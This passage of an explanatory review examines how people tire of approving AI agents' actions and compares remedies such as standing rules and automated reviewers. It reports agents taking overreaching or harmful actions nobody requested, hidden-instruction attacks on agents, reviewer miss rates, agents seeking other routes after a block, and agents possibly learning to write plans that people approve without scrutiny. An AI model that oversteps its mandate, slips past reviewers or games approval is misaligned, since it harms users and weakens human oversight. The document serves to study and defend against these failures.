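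Lee and colleagues had 40 volunteers match tweets about Covid-19 to the misconceptions they expressed, collecting 2,400 labels in all. Sorting the tweets with a simple rule significantly reduced the total time, and quality remained high. Annotation times on control items did not differ significantly (p = 0.200; an erratum corrected the inequality sign), so it is less likely that the faster people happened to get the better order.

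Starting with easy items may help only beginners, since experienced annotators have less to learn from them. It also leaves the hardest items for the end, when people may be tired. If a project runs out of money halfway through, it will have labelled only the easy half. Active learning tends to start with hard items instead. A short set of easy items at the start might provide much of the benefit without the need to sort the rest.

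### Breaks, rotation and choosing who answers

Breaks seem more likely to keep people working than to make them more accurate. In the studies already described, breaks with comics kept some online workers working longer without clearly changing their accuracy. Airport screeners got worse over a longer shift only when the workload was high.

Neither study tested a rest schedule for people who approve an AI agent's actions. A five-minute break every hour takes about 8% of working time, but it is worthwhile if it prevents even a few serious mistakes. It is also unclear whether a break gets people to read requests again once they have fallen into the habit of not reading them.

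Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, and shifts that divide long or risky tasks among several supervisors. They also suggest moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it alone. Records from the Japanese bank give some support to varied work. But when a task is divided, each new supervisor has to find out what the agent has done so far. If supervisors change every half hour, it could be that none of them understands the task well.

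A system could also send each question to whoever is in the best condition to answer it. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's dissertation, tested this only with simulated annotators. Each of three groups of 30 answered up to 1,224 questions over two simulated days. Annotators became tired after 50 answers and more tired after every 20 beyond that. Each step lowered their accuracy by either 2% or 4%, values Mortágua chose because she found no measurements to use.

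When the system accounted for mood and fatigue as well as past accuracy, it collected 37% more correct labels with the 2% penalty and 42% more with the 4% penalty. The trained model's accuracy improved by only 2.5% and 3.7%, respectively.

These gains depend heavily on the simulation. The system was given the rule that made the annotators tired, which no real system would have. The alternative was also easy to beat, because choosing people only by past accuracy can send most questions to the same few. In the simulation, someone who answered all 408 questions in two consecutive work periods would lose 36 or 72 percentage points of accuracy. Mortágua didn't test sharing the questions equally, which would have given each person about 14 questions and made nobody tired.

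A real system would also need to find out how people feel, but asking them adds more questions to their day. Mortágua suggests measuring pupil size or heart rate instead, but many employees would object. Mitchell and colleagues warn that even tracking how quickly people review requests is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge performance.

### Changing the look of warnings

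Habituation depends on repetition, so a warning that changes its appearance may hold people's attention longer. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning and kept falling after that. It fell less when the warning changed its appearance. A separate experiment that tracked mouse movements gave a similar result.

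Brain activity doesn't show whether people make safer choices. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), from the same research group, also followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones. People heeded the permission warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was smaller for those whose warnings changed appearance. Responding to these warnings is fairly close to approving an agent's actions, although coding agents ask for permission more often than most people install apps. People might also get used to the changes in appearance over several months.

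Changing a warning can cause the misreadings described earlier. If the "yes" button moves from left to right, someone who clicks by habit will give the wrong answer. Rewording the question carries the same risk. A safer design would vary only the colour, border or picture, and keep the wording and button positions the same. If the appearance changed only for the riskiest requests, the change would also signal risk. However, a new border can't help someone who reads the command and still doesn't understand it.

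### Standing rules

A standing rule, such as "never delete my files", lets a person answer a question in advance. In Yan's experiment, 35 people wrote four such rules before supervising an agent through the simulated day. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Another 34 people approved or refused each of the agent's 18 actions. For the remaining 44, a language model had decided which ten actions needed approval, including all seven that went beyond the user's request.

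| | User approves every action | Model decides what to ask about | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Requests for overreaching actions approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules got fewer requests than those who approved every action, but they didn't reliably save time and they blocked the fewest overreaching actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the model, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

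The rules were weak mainly because most of them left the decision to the user. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. The agent carried out 148 overreaching actions in this group. Users had approved 133 of these when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. Rules blocked 31 of the 46 overreaching actions they settled (67%), while users blocked 66 of the 199 they were asked about (33%).

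The approval rate was high partly because people who strongly objected to an action, such as an agent reading their messages, could choose "never" and so weren't asked about it. But when automatic decisions are included, 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. The experiment can't show why, but people may have felt protected by the rules they had written, or may have examined requests less closely because there were fewer of them.

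Broad categories also make firm rules hard to write. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride that the user had requested. But that can't explain why 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for private information, because every such action in the simulated day was an overreach. They didn't know which actions were coming, so it was reasonable to want to decide case by case.

Yan recruited some of the rule-writers after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. The session lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. Rules might save more time over longer use, because people write them only once. Yan suggests showing users how many requests an "ask" rule would produce before they choose it, and offering narrower rules, such as permission to message one particular person.

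The software also has to recognise which rule applies. In a separate test, Yan simulated "never" rules for different kinds of action and had a language model sort software tools into those kinds. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked, and it stopped 4% that it should have let through.

Software can also learn a person's rules from their past choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations. Their system predicted people's choices correctly 85.1% of the time, and its most confident predictions were correct 94.4% of the time. Without any record of a person's earlier choices, its accuracy was 66.9%.

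These figures measure agreement with the user, which isn't the same as safety. Wu and colleagues found that people often gave too much or too little permission. A system that learned from the rule-writers in Yan's experiment would learn to approve overreaching actions.

### Letting software take the routine decisions

Automated review removes most permission requests. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's working environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

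The reviewer did far better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, missing only 11% of the dangerous commands. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, the reviewer missed 12% of the attacks, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come only from preparing for known ones. These figures don't measure how often the reviewer misses dangerous actions in ordinary use, where attacks are much rarer and the agent's mistakes may look different.

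Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged, using a language model to judge harm. The AI took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users had chosen which type of review to use, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs.

Anthropic commissioned other tests from Trajectory Labs, which used web pages and files with hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's recent models with automated review. But only 0.09% succeeded without a reviewer, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. The value of a reviewer is clearer in the results for OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access to the computer, and 5.83% of the time with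 OpenAI's own automated reviewer.

A reviewer that blocks too much becomes another source of interruptions. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a similar system at the programming software company Cursor. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and sends its reasons to the agent, which can often find another way. Only about 7% of conversations interrupt the user even once. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions the reviewer misses, so the low number of interruptions could be due to either good judgement or a lax standard.

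The reviewer can also be inconsistent. During development, Cursor's team looked for cases where it gave different answers to the same request, such as allowing it six times and blocking it four times. They took this to mean that the reviewer's instructions were unclear.

Sending a blocked agent to look for another route is also risky, because the reviewer may miss a later dangerous action. If the reviewer misses 11% of dangerous actions and an agent tries three different dangerous routes, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. The real chance is probably lower, because an agent usually responds to a block by choosing something safer. Still, the risk is a good reason to involve a person after a few blocks in a row. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

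### People who see only the rare cases

Automated review changes which decisions are left to people. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and an automated reviewer flags 400, including 89 of the dangerous ones. If people check only the flagged actions, more than one in five will be dangerous, instead of one in 100. That should make them more alert, since people tend to miss rare targets. But they won't see the 11 dangerous actions the reviewer missed, and they may know little about what the agent was doing when a request arrives.

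Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI agents also gradually lose the skills they need to do it. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. Careless approvals could then make later systems worse, because if developers treat approval as a sign of success in training, an agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that people approve without much thought.

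The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to do their own work. For instance, Mitchell and colleagues cite early research that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding doesn't show that fewer permission requests make someone a worse supervisor. Anthropic's testers had plenty of practice approving commands, and most still approved the dangerous one. The skill worth protecting is probably understanding the work itself, such as knowing what a command will do.

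Several of the measures Mitchell and colleagues propose would give people more to think about. A system could have users write down their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or ask at a risky moment, "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Employers could have staff regularly work without AI, or could plant known errors in an agent's output to check whether anyone notices. The paper draws on earlier research for most of these ideas but doesn't test any of them on people supervising agents.

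Adding a question about assumptions to each request would give tired supervisors even more to do. If each question took 20 seconds to answer, a supervisor with 100 requests a day would spend an extra 33 minutes on them. People would also soon find a stock answer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. They reply to three other objections (that people will adapt, that better tools will solve the problem and that safer AI will make supervision unnecessary), but none of these is about the extra time.

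The objection is weaker if the extra steps apply only to important decisions, as Mitchell and colleagues intend. Asking the question five times a day would take less than two minutes, and automated review could free that time by handling routine requests. Practice without AI is harder to fit in, because one afternoon a week is a tenth of a person's working time. An employer may not want to give up that much output to prevent a loss of skill that nobody has measured.

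### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Problem addressed | Strength of evidence | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches, or questions between tasks | Interruption | Moderate for phone notifications, weak for AI queries | The agent waits, and people forget the context |
| Grouping by type | Slower answers after a switch | Moderate in laboratories, untested for AI queries | Boredom, and misreading when the type changes |
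| Easy items first | Learning a new task | One study of 40 volunteers | Hard items come when people are tired |
| Breaks and rotation | Tiredness and boredom | Mixed, and untested for approving agents' actions | Lost time and handovers |
| Choosing people by mood and fatigue | Tired annotators | Simulation only | Surveillance, or more questions |
| Warnings that change appearance | Habituation | Moderate for security warnings | Mistakes if buttons or wording change |
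| Standing rules | Repeated requests | One experiment: fewer requests but weaker protection | Rules that are too broad or decide nothing |
| Automated review | Too many requests, and careless approval | Large effects, mostly in companies' own tests | Missed dangers, and less practice for people |
| Extra thinking steps and practice without AI | Careless approval and loss of skill | Untested for supervising agents | More work |
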